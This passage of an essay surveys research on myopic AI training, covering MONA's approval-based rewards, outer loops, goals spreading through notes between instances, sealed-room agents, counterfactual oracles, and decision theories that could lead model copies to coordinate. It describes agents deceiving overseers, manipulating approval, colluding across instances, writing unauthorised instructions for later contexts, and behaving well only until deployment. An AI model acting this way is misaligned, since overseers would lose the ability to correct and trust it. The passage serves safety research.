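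Alex Turner added that the conversion proves too much. It works even if the approval scores are random, and nobody would expect random scores to encourage an agent to seek power.

Ngo replied that useful approval isn't random. Suppose an overseer approves of actions that should lead to the agent collecting more berries. If gaining power would help the agent do that, accurate approval will encourage it to gain power too. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. But Ngo said that an overseer who can spot such an attempt could also penalise it under ordinary training.

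Ngo objected on practical grounds that approval moves the burden of prediction from the agent to the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under myopic training, the overseer must judge the email immediately. Under ordinary training, the overseer can give a reward of 0 at first, wait for the reply, and then give a high or low reward, which the algorithm passes back to the decision to send the email. Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. He preferred to give that job to the overseer, with the agent's help if necessary, because nobody could yet trust the agent to judge what is good.

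Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole run before giving approval to each action in it. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and thought it would bring back the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the email promises a customer a feature that doesn't exist, and the customer sends a delighted reply. An overseer judging the email alone may check whether the promise is true, but one who waits for the reply may just see a happy customer and approve. If ten actions together mislead the overseer about the final result, all ten get approval, as they would under ordinary training. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a given number of actions should not wait that many actions before giving approval.

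The frozen-model experiment later supported Ngo's warning about using results, but the overseer may still be able to look at some consequences. In a discussion of MONA, Shah recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent some simple errors while giving the agent little opportunity to set anything up in advance.

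Ngo's most difficult objection applies even when the overseer doesn't wait. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade them, and they will approve of the paragraph that leads to it. If they can't imagine that much detail, Ngo argued, they also can't judge the early steps of complex projects. For example, an overseer has to know which bolts a rocket will need in order to reward an agent for making them months in advance.

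Lindner conceded to Filan that a policy of this kind could earn the highest approval, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. He said the example starts with an agent that already makes long-term plans against its overseer, whereas training usually starts with a more innocent agent and improves it gradually. Filan imagined an agent that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and more generous with their ratings. An overseer who predicts their own future approval, and counts it in the chemical's favour, would push the agent toward stronger versions. Lindner could not say why this wouldn't work and thought the question was how likely it was.

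MONA's main experiments suggest that Shah was right about imperfect approval, at least for simple tasks. Crude approval was enough to prevent multi-step hacks. But a set of ten tests or a short loan summary is easier to judge than an early step in building a rocket, so the experiments don't answer Ngo's objection about difficult tasks.

### Keeping the overseer ahead of the agent

By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah broadly agreed that they differed on whether an overseer can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people often judge by learned habits and rules. For example, most people, without first calculating the results, reject killing one person to give their organs to five others. But he agreed that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences. His case for approval therefore depends on keeping the overseer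 more capable than the agent.

The overseer can be a person helped by AI systems, so the person doesn't have to be cleverer than the AI being trained. In iterated amplification, which Christiano also developed, a person breaks a hard judgement into smaller questions and gets help from copies of the current AI system. The person and the copies together oversee the next version, and they can take hours over a decision that the new agent makes in a second. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and the judge and one of the systems together oversee the other.

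An agent trained this way could be more capable than any person while remaining less capable than its combined overseer. It could also come up with ideas that the overseer hadn't thought of but would have found with enough time. Ngo agreed that amplification was an important line of research, but he questioned using it to produce approval, since the same powerful overseer could give a more accurate reward by looking at actual outcomes.

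Whether he is right depends on what limits the overseer. Waiting will improve the overseer's judgement if it mostly lacks information that will arrive later, as with the email, but may make its judgement worse if the agent can influence that information. An amplified overseer can investigate an action more thoroughly without waiting, so it probably benefits less from seeing the outcome.

A developer can partly test this by giving overseers work in which experts have planted flaws and checking how often the overseers find them, with and without AI assistance. If assistance helps with hour-long tasks but makes no difference to day-long ones, the agent's steps should be shorter than a day. Overseers may do worse when the agent is trying to persuade them, so some of the planted flaws should come with convincing explanations.

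### Long-term forecasts from short-term rewards

Some answers are hard to score immediately, even for a very capable overseer. If a model wants only a high reward soon after it answers, it has no reason to forecast an election three months away accurately, only to impress whoever grades the forecast today. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) describes a way to get honest long-term forecasts from such a model, based mostly on ideas from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research.

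The developer divides the forecast into a chain of one-month predictions. In August, the model predicts its September forecast. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the result of the November election. The developer scores each answer a month later, the first two by how close they were to the next forecast and the last by the actual result.

Suppose the penalty is the squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible later values. By October, a candidate's chance of winning will be 80% if the latest polls are good and 50% if they are bad. In September, good and bad polls are equally likely, so the best answer is 65%. In August, the model's September answer is equally likely to be 65% or 45%, so its August answer is 55%. That is also the candidate's chance of winning as seen from August, although the model's August penalty depends only on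 its September answer.

If the September answer turns out to be 65%, the October answer is 80% and the candidate wins, the penalties are:

- August: (0.55 − 0.65)² = 0.01
- September: (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.0225
- October: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04

The chain needs a real result at the end. Without one, the model could say 90% every month and never receive a penalty.

A repeated bias can build up along the chain. Suppose the model adds two percentage points of optimism to each answer and predicts that its later answers will have the same bias. October's forecast is then 2 points too high, September's 4 and August's 6, so the August forecast is 61% instead of 55%. Arun notes that such bias adds up linearly under a squared-error penalty but grows exponentially under a logarithmic one. Training should gradually remove it, because each answer loses reward for the bias it adds. Errors from a simple lack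 of forecasting skill shouldn't build up this way.

Most of the other weaknesses concern the final result. If the question is whether AI systems will seize control, the systems that seize it might also control the rewards. The last forecast would then be whatever those systems would reward, and the earlier forecasts would follow it. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that will be settled well before any takeover. The final result can also be measured incorrectly. A model asked which safety test will work best may name the one that will score highest on the developer's benchmark, even if that test fails on real systems.

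A forecast can also make itself come true. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts a race, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the prediction proves correct. The model also has to believe that the developer will come back in September and score its answer. If it suspects a test with no later reward, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately, so developers would need a record of keeping such promises.

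The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that moves each estimate toward the next one. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the current situation, and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, r is 0 until the result arrives and γ is 1. If α is 0.1, September's answer of 65% moves August's 55% up to 56%. Many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms learn about distant rewards this way. Recursive forecasting thus produces long-term predictions from a series of short-term ones. This is useful for answering questions, but risky if the model can also act between forecasts and make them come true.

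Using these forecasts as the approval in MONA would mean training another system to score well on them. Arun warns against this because that system could learn to tamper with whatever the forecasts measure. The overseer would also face the same problem as with a prediction market, knowing that an action should lead to a good result but not how.

### What an overseer cannot foresee

AlphaGo's move 37 is the standard example of what an agent might fail to learn when the overseer supplies the foresight. *MONA* points out that ordinary training could find such a move safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. In most real work the reward is imperfect, so a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward.

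Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is a good example. When Lee returned to the board, he thought about the move for a long time and didn't treat it as a mistake. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand some of its point. A top player might therefore have given it a fairly high score, even without being able to come up with it.

Filan thinks some of the openings that AI later introduced are better examples. They look bad until one works through about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts around 200. An overseer who could explore those ten moves might learn to approve of these openings. A developer could also lengthen the agent's training horizon to cover those moves, but this would give the agent more room to hack.

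Lindner expects the loss to be tolerable for many uses because evaluating ideas is easier than having them. He often sees research proposals from students that he recognises as excellent but would not have thought of himself. He thinks an agent trained on this kind of judgement could become a much better researcher than its overseer, but he doesn't claim that it would match what ordinary training can achieve with the right reward.

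Approval also takes time and money to collect. MONA needs slightly less computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through a long run, but Lindner agreed that the expense of approval probably outweighs this saving. In some of the team's experiments, MONA made up part of the difference by learning good first steps early, so the agent spent more of its training in useful situations.

Nobody knows how much performance would be lost on a hard task. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program using MONA, with approval from a strong amateur or a program of that level. If the trained program played only slightly better than the amateur, relying on an overseer's foresight would mean a large loss in performance. If it beat professionals, Ngo's objection would look much weaker. Lindner liked the idea and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo already exist.

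## Keeping later results from reaching an earlier stage

MONA controls how training credits each action, but other factors also affect which behaviour persists. Developers compare trained models and keep the best ones, and instances work in environments that earlier instances have changed. A system can therefore receive only immediate reward and still end up behaving in ways that bring later benefits.

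### When developers keep the best performers

In population-based training, a developer trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. The ordinary updates to each model are the inner loop, and the replacements are the outer loop. Even if the inner loop uses only the present reward, the outer loop compares models that have been acting for some time, and a model does better in that comparison if its earlier actions made its current situation easier.

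Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, were the first to demonstrate this. Theirs was the study in which Q-learning sometimes taught agents to give reward to the next day's agent. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, and the original rewards were:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
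|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but reduces the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic agent should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the agent gives up reward now to get more later.

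Each agent was a single number that set its probability of defecting. It learned by a simple policy-gradient method with a discount factor of 0. Without an outer loop, the agents almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop that, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%, ranked only by their reward at the last step of the interval. Large populations now often failed by learning to cooperate, although the rewards had not changed. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, the larger ones failed more often, probably because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent. Shorter intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to copy such an agent, also led to more failures.

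Agents sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every step and so used only one reward at a time. The researchers' explanation is that an agent inclined to cooperate has probably just cooperated, so it tends to be in a better position than a habitual defector. To check this, they tried an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that a longer horizon and the correlation between an agent's inclination and its position are separate causes of cooperation.

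The same correlation explains the Q-learning failures, which needed no outer loop. They occurred in 10 of 30 runs, after the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without an unusual start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

None of these agents could have been planning, since one number can't represent a plan. Selection gave them a habit that happened to be useful later. People disagree about whether it would give a large model a habit or a plan. In forum discussions, some expect an outer loop to copy whatever behaviour worked in the past, while others expect planners to win because they can adapt before experiencing a loss.

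### Making users easier to predict

The same researchers simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by ending up with a more predictable audience.

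The experiment included 20 trials with 20 learners in each, with and without an outer loop that acted every ten steps. The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among systems with the same accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more change only above 60% accuracy. Below that, it was associated with less change, perhaps because weak learners couldn't exploit the effect. The simulation guaranteed some drift, and one type of user usually took over within a few hundred steps. The results show that selection can accelerate such changes, but not how large the changes are on real news sites.

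Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. If an agent cooperates, the next agent in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

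On the simulated news site, swapping had no clear effect on the drift when there was an outer loop, and it made learning harder when there wasn't. Each copy of the site develops its own audience, so a learner that moves to another copy may need to make different predictions.

Swapping also works only if the learners are competitors. If a developer runs a thousand instances of one model and moves them between projects every hour, the next instance on each project has the same weights as the last. A sacrifice by one instance then benefits a copy of it, and training on that copy's reward changes the weights they share.

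### Outer loops for language models

Nobody appears to have published a version of the prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a forum post by one of the original researchers, proposed one and explained why it would be difficult. The test evaluates a training method, so a developer would first have to give a finished model the goal. If the goal is in the prompt, the result may depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on immediate rewards would be simpler, and the post treats failing the test after such training as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But a model might cooperate only because it imitates far-sighted people in its training text, or defect because that text included the original paper and it recognises the test.

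Researchers have now applied outer loops to language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a model in parallel and replaced those that fell far behind with copies of better ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, this method did better than eight independent runs with the same computing budget, so other developers have a reason to adopt it.

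Xu and colleagues didn't test for myopia, and their inner loop isn't myopic, because it rewards a whole response or series of tool calls at the end. But they compared models on a fixed set of validation tasks, which no model could have made easier by acting differently earlier. This largely blocks the route found in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, because that route requires a score that depends on a situation the agent has already influenced.

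The prisoner's dilemma shows why this works. If a coin toss sets the previous move before each comparison, defecting earns an average of 0 and cooperating earns −0.5. The outer loop then favours defectors, as the designers intended.

A developer who chooses between models by hand also acts as an outer loop, though probably a weak one. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a chatbot for a month, each with its own group of users, and keeps the version with the best ratings in the last week. This favours a version that spent the first three weeks making its users dependent on it or driving away the critical ones. The company can avoid this by giving every version new users for the final week, but it would then learn less about how well each version serves the same people over time, which may be what it wanted to know.

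### When the environment carries over

Resetting the situation is easy in a simulation, but the effects of real work usually carry over. A coding agent that disables an awkward test today makes it easier for tomorrow's work to pass. A reviewer who has read hundreds of confident explanations from one model may become less critical of the next. If a developer trains a system on human ratings, the system can also get better ratings by changing what people like.

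Myopic training gives the first instance no credit when its changes to the surroundings help later instances, but it does reward later instances for taking advantage of those changes. An agent may also have learned within its training episodes to value rewards a few steps away. If its actions plainly affect what happens after an episode ends, it might value those later rewards too. Training with a discount factor of 0 avoids teaching the agent to value future rewards.

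The most direct remedy is to restore a saved copy of the environment before each episode. If that's impossible, the developer can choose reviewers at random from a large group and make each reward final before the next stage begins.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a paper on systems that only answer questions, shows why the timing of rewards matters. Suppose a developer believes that no message of 5 bits or fewer can be dangerous, but wants to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The developer could ask one system for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if the developer can check the first 5 bits, reward the first system and shut it down before starting the second. If both rewards depend on the complete answer, the two systems could together produce a dangerous 10-bit message.

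These remedies restrict what a system can be used for. A company can't restore its customers to the state they were in last month, and half of a research project may be impossible to judge on its own. In these cases the developer has to rely on approval given before the results arrive.

### Goals that spread through notes

Instances can also influence one another without training, through the text they leave behind. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen argues that this could make short-term motives unstable. Among many thousands of instances, only one has to start pursuing a long-term goal. It might do so by chance, because someone gave it a hugely ambitious task, or because it hid a mistake and went to greater and greater lengths to keep it hidden. An instance that wants reward might notice that nobody gives rewards outside training, and reconsider what it wants.

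An instance with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit other instances, which it could do through memory files, chat channels, shared code or unauthorised copies of itself. An instance that cares only about its current reward has no comparable reason to protect or spread that preference. Mallen therefore expects long-term goals to have an advantage in influencing later instances.

How far a goal spreads depends as much on how many instances read each note as on what the note says. Suppose 200 later instances read a note, and 1% of them adopt its goal and write a similar note for 200 others. Each instance that adopts the goal then passes it to two more on average, so the goal spreads. If only 50 instances read each note, each one that adopts the goal passes it to 0.5 more on average, and the chain dies out after reaching an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 instances, including the first.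 The 1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure.

This makes memory that lasts for a whole deployment riskier than notes kept within one job. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* also distinguishes long-term memory, which persists across many tasks, from the working memory that a few instances share during one task.

A commenter on that essay was less worried, arguing that text memories should put less pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does, so if training didn't produce a desire for power, deployment is very unlikely to. The commenter acknowledged that this argument is weaker if a developer works hard to prevent such goals in training but does nothing about them afterwards. A more recent essay, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls such spread the most plausible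 way for current systems to become consistently hostile. It still describes the outcome as quite unlikely for now, because those systems are unreliable and not very good at stealth or long-term planning.

There is already evidence for part of the mechanism. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into summaries for later contexts, including 27 in a single run (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*). Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way. In the cybersecurity tests described in *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, summaries carried false assumptions through several handoffs.

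The evidence so far shows that models write such notes and that false assumptions persist, but not that a long-term goal spreads from one instance to many. The argument that such a goal would prevail also depends on later instances being fairly easy to persuade, and a model with stable values might ignore the note or report it.

Redwood Research recommends limiting channels that people can't read, continuing to audit models during deployment, and using monitors that keep no memory between checks. It recommends paraphrasing some messages too, before they reach the monitor. A developer can also delete notes after each job or let only a separate program write to long-term memory. Agents then learn less from experience, so one that spent an hour working out why a customer's server keeps failing may have to work it out again next week.

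### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a more drastic setup, in which nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until all its rewards for the episode are final. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. An agent that cares only about the current episode then has nothing to gain from power outside the room, because it couldn't use that power until its rewards were final.

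The agent still learns from all its earlier episodes. It starts with a huge collection of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans each episode using the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This happens more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from the mentor.

The paper assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include both the true model of the world and the mentor's true way of acting. Under this assumption, it proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of the agent calling on the mentor falls toward zero.

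Sealing the room isn't enough to prove safety, because the agent could be mistaken about where its reward comes from. It might believe that its reward is the number in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator types. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all the evidence. An agent with the mistaken belief could try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the memory.

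The researchers deal with this by penalising models that use a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of about 1,000. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events inside and outside at once.

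The second main assumption is therefore that every sufficiently accurate model with a dangerous definition of reward needs more memory than the true model. Given this assumption, the paper proves that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The evidence for the assumption is indirect. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

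An important limit on this result is that the proof doesn't cover the period before the agent settles on harmless models. The researchers argue informally that, long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards. No real computer could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. A neural network trained in the same room might not have the same aims, and a developer who kept the best networks after many episodes would add an outer loop.

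The room also makes the agent much less useful, because the agent can't browse the web, run an experiment or respond to events. The operator has to score a proposed cancer treatment before anyone can try it, so the agent earns reward for a convincing proposal, whether or not the treatment works. The researchers suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal, which could gradually make operators better judges. They also consider whether the agent could threaten the operator with harm outside the room. They think the risk is limited because the operator could defeat any such threat by leaving and doing nothing, though the operator would then lose whatever useful work the agent had done.

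### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads it

A sealed room is particularly bad for forecasts, since the operator can't wait inside for three months to see whether a forecast comes true. Scoring the forecast later creates a different problem, because a published forecast can influence the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that can be scored on real results but can't raise its score by influencing them.

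After the oracle answers, a random event decides what happens. Usually, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and then people read the answer. Occasionally, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real result and scores the answer automatically. The researchers call this an erasure. If F is the result and o is the oracle's answer, a suitable reward is

−I(F − o)²

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the average result it expects if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers can't improve its score, because it has no score to improve when there are readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two parallel worlds, with no causal path to the reward from the world in which people see the answer.

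Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted one. The network learned to predict 6 for a company with a fixed profit of 6. When investors read this, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction was wrong.

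An oracle scored on published predictions could be exactly right by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But its prediction would then help cause the result. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

Whether this inaccuracy matters depends on the question. It does little harm if the answer can't affect the result, as with tomorrow's weather. It's an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop coming true once somebody acts on them. But an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast is published needs a different system.

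Training on erased answers also requires many questions. If 1% of answers are erased and the oracle needs 1,000 scored examples, it has to answer about 100,000 questions. Users have to do without the erased answers, including any they urgently need. They can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. Users don't lose real answers, but the variant relies on that model instead of on real erasures.

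The questions must also have results that software can measure without people interfering. Users who ask whether a medical treatment will work must be prepared to test it after an erasure, even though they haven't seen the oracle's answer. A question about the next ten years can't be scored until those years have passed.

Finally, the oracle must optimize only its score on the current question. Suppose it answers one question a day and optimizes its total score for the month. It could use Monday's published answer to make a company more predictable, which would raise its score if an erasure happened on Friday. Armstrong and O'Rourke end the episode after each question to remove this incentive. A developer would still have to check that no outer loop, shared memory or lasting change in the market connects Friday's score to Monday's answer.

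## Whether separate instances would act together

Clearing an instance's memory and resetting its surroundings remove the ordinary ways it could help a later instance. But instances of one model still share weights, so an instance can often predict what another will do by working out what it would do itself. Each might then give something up for the others without communicating, even if each pursues only its own reward.

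### The button, with everyone's reward filled in

In the toy problem from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button gives an agent 1 unit of reward and costs the next episode's agent 10, and refraining stands for deception. An agent's reward for its own episode depends on its own choice and on its predecessor's:

| This agent | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | −9 | 1 |
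| Refrains | −10 | 0 |

The predecessor has already chosen, and pressing is better by 1 in either column, so a purely myopic agent presses. If every agent presses, each gets −9 (except the first, which has no predecessor), whereas each would get 0 if they all refrained.

Suppose the agent is sure that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. The two must then have made the same choice, so the only possible results are 0 if both refrain and −9 if neither does, and refraining looks better by 9. This way of thinking is called superrationality. The agent still doesn't care about its successor, but it refrains because its own refraining is evidence that its predecessor refrained too.

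Refraining can have the higher expected reward even if the agent's choice doesn't always match its predecessor's. Suppose the agent puts the chance that its predecessor refrained at 60% if it refrains itself, and at 45% if it presses. Refraining then has an expected reward of −10 × 0.4 = −4, and pressing has 1 − 10 × 0.55 = −4.5. In general, refraining is better whenever the first probability is more than ten percentage points above the second. The gap could easily be larger than that for instances with identical weights and similar prompts, if they reason this way at all.

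The argument is weaker when agents know their position in the sequence. The first agent has no predecessor, so it presses. The second knows this, so its own refraining can't be evidence that the first refrained, and it presses too. The same reasoning applies to every later agent. A developer might therefore make this kind of cooperation less likely by telling each instance its position, provided the instance believes it. This doesn't help against an agent that follows whatever policy it would have chosen before learning its position.

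It is also unclear what the 10 units would represent for a real system. Xu and Hubinger suggest continued existence, since a system that fails to deceive may undergo a large training update. Another candidate is deployment, which might be unlikely for any one instance but very valuable to it.

### An agent that doesn't know when it is

An agent may also refrain from pressing the button without cooperating with other agents. Suppose pressing it instead takes 10 units of reward from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability q to being after step 1,000, its expected reward is 1 − 10q for pressing and 0 for refraining, so it refrains when q is above 10%.

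If there are 1,100 steps and every step seems equally likely, q is about 9%, and the agent just barely prefers to press. With 1,200 steps, q is about 17% and pressing has an expected reward of −0.67. A completely selfish agent then prefers not to press, because it might be one of the agents that pressing would harm.

Uncertainty about who gets the credit can have the same effect. Xu and Hubinger describe two myopic agents, Alice and Bob, who each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. An agent never does worse by defecting. But suppose there is a 50% chance that each agent gets the other's reward. If only one defects, each now expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is then better whether the other agent cooperates (1 rather than 0.5) or defects (0.5 rather than −1). So a developer who pools or shuffles rewards between instances,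 perhaps to make training more stable, may give selfish instances a reason to cooperate.

For deception, the important uncertainty is whether the system is in training or deployment. A system that can't tell might behave well in case it is in training, or pass up an opportunity that is only worth taking in deployment.

### Owing one's existence to a predecessor

Philosophers call the third case counterfactual mugging. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks you for money. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid you a much larger sum, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, yet people who would pay end up with more money on average.

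The version for myopic agents has two buttons. STOP ends the whole environment and gives the current agent a reward of 1. DEFERENCE gives the current agent −1 and the agent in the previous episode 10. STOP gives the current agent more, but its predecessor could also have pressed STOP, and had good reason to if it expected its successor to press it. An agent might therefore conclude that it exists only because it is the kind of agent that defers. It might even be a simulation that the predecessor is running to predict whether its successor will defer.

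General reasoning about what its successor will do may be enough for the predecessor, without a full simulation. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed system could reason about whether it would exist if it had ignored earlier versions' values, and then serve those values a little where this barely interferes with its own goals. Old aims could then survive along a chain of systems, even if each system's goals concern only the present.

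The numbers warrant some caution. An agent that cares only about its reward and values not existing at 0 would be worse off existing with a loss of 1. Deferring makes sense if the agent values existence for its own sake, or if it expects its own successor to defer too, which would give it a net reward of 10 − 1 = 9.

### A myopic system with a harmful goal

A system could reject all three lines of reasoning and still be dangerous because of its immediate goals. An agent that tried to do well in training one step at a time would be myopic, but it could behave just as a deceptive agent would. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that for any sequence of actions, some myopic goal would produce it. Showing that a system is myopic is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

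Xu and Hubinger think such a case is unlikely because "do well in training" seems more complicated than most objectives that developers would set, and because they see no way to reach it through small changes that each improve performance. The first reason is debatable, since a single goal that works in every training task may be simpler than a separate goal for each.

A well-meant myopic goal can also go wrong because the agent makes a mistake, which myopia does not prevent. For example, an agent that imitates people might see somebody buy paperclips, conclude that people acquire paperclips, and start turning everything into paperclips.

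### Designing an agent that won't make deals

Decision theories are rules for choosing an action given what one believes and wants. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, treat the dispute between them as one about how an agent's decision should affect its beliefs about the outcome. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. One that follows evidential decision theory also considers what the action is a sign of. One that follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if its way of reasoning gave the same answer everywhere it is used. In the first button problem, a myopic agent that follows causal decision theory presses the button, while one that follows either of the others may refrain if its predecessor is similar enough.

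Xu and Hubinger propose looking for a "dumb decision theory" that leaves an agent unable to cooperate in these ways. The agent would always defect against copies of itself, cheat on any deal that depends on such reasoning, and refuse counterfactual muggings. It would never doubt its place in time, turn itself into another kind of agent, or build one.

Causal decision theory provides the first two and the refusal of muggings, but not the last. Agents that can keep deals do better in many situations, so a causal agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to become one that can keep them. Xu and Hubinger say causal decision theory "might" deal with uncertainty about time. That seems too optimistic, because the calculation with the 10% threshold counts only the effects of pressing, so a causal agent that is unsure what time it is will also refrain from pressing.

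Making the agent certain of where it is may not help because, as one commenter pointed out, it can be certain that it is in a simulation. The boxed agent of Michael Cohen and colleagues, which plans with the single most probable model of the world, has the same weakness if that model describes a simulation. The commenter thought developers would have to instil a very specific belief, roughly that people created the agent and that no other intelligence arranged those people. Doing this reliably might be about as hard as giving the agent good aims.

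### Lonely causal decision theory

A larger problem is that deception usually benefits an agent through ordinary cause and effect. Adam Shimi and Hubinger show this with a guessing game in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). In each round, an agent earns reward by choosing the same action as a person. If it gets every early round wrong, the person in the last round copies the agent's previous action, and that round is worth more than all the others together. An agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about its total reward will fail the early rounds on purpose.

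Their alternative is lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), in which an agent chooses as if its decision could not change any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. The agent has a diagram of what causes what, with every agent's decisions labeled. Before choosing, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to those other decisions, and uses a fixed forecast of them instead. In the guessing game, an LCDT agent sees no benefit in failing early, so it guesses correctly each time.

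Another of their games has an agent that can't tell training from deployment and doesn't remember earlier rounds. In the smallest version, defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game. Cooperating in training leads to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns nothing. An agent that defects with probability p expects

p + 4p(1 − p)

The best probability of defecting, p, is 5/8, which gives a payoff of about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. An agent that planned its policy in advance would therefore behave well three-eighths of the time in the hope of reaching deployment. An LCDT agent always defects. It believes its choice in training can't affect whether it is deployed, because that depends on an overseer's decision, and it knows that defecting gives it a higher payoff in deployment. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because an agent that defects in training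 reveals its bad incentives while people can still address them.

LCDT limits an agent's beliefs about whom it can influence, not how far ahead it cares, and this limit is a serious drawback. An LCDT agent sees no point in asking someone to open a door. If a person's judgement determines its reward, it is indifferent between all its actions, because it thinks none of them will affect the judgement. LCDT would therefore fit very badly with MONA, or with any method that relies on human approval at the moment of choice. Its main use would be simulation, which doesn't require influencing anyone, and in particular the simulation of HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person consults copies of themselves.

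The comments under the post contain several objections:

- **The burnt kite.** An agent considers burning a kite that someone is flying. It must assume that this won't change what the person does, so it predicts a person steering a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted this, because the agent would hold the inconsistent picture only while choosing and would keep learning from an accurate one.
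- **Swapped buttons.** The agent predicts that a person will press button A and rewires it to do what B did. The person's decision hasn't changed, but its effect has. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring. That helps only if somebody is looking.
- **Side effects.** An agent might delete itself to free up disk space, expecting its future self to carry on as before. It could also do great harm to people for a tiny gain if the harm consisted in changing what they could do.
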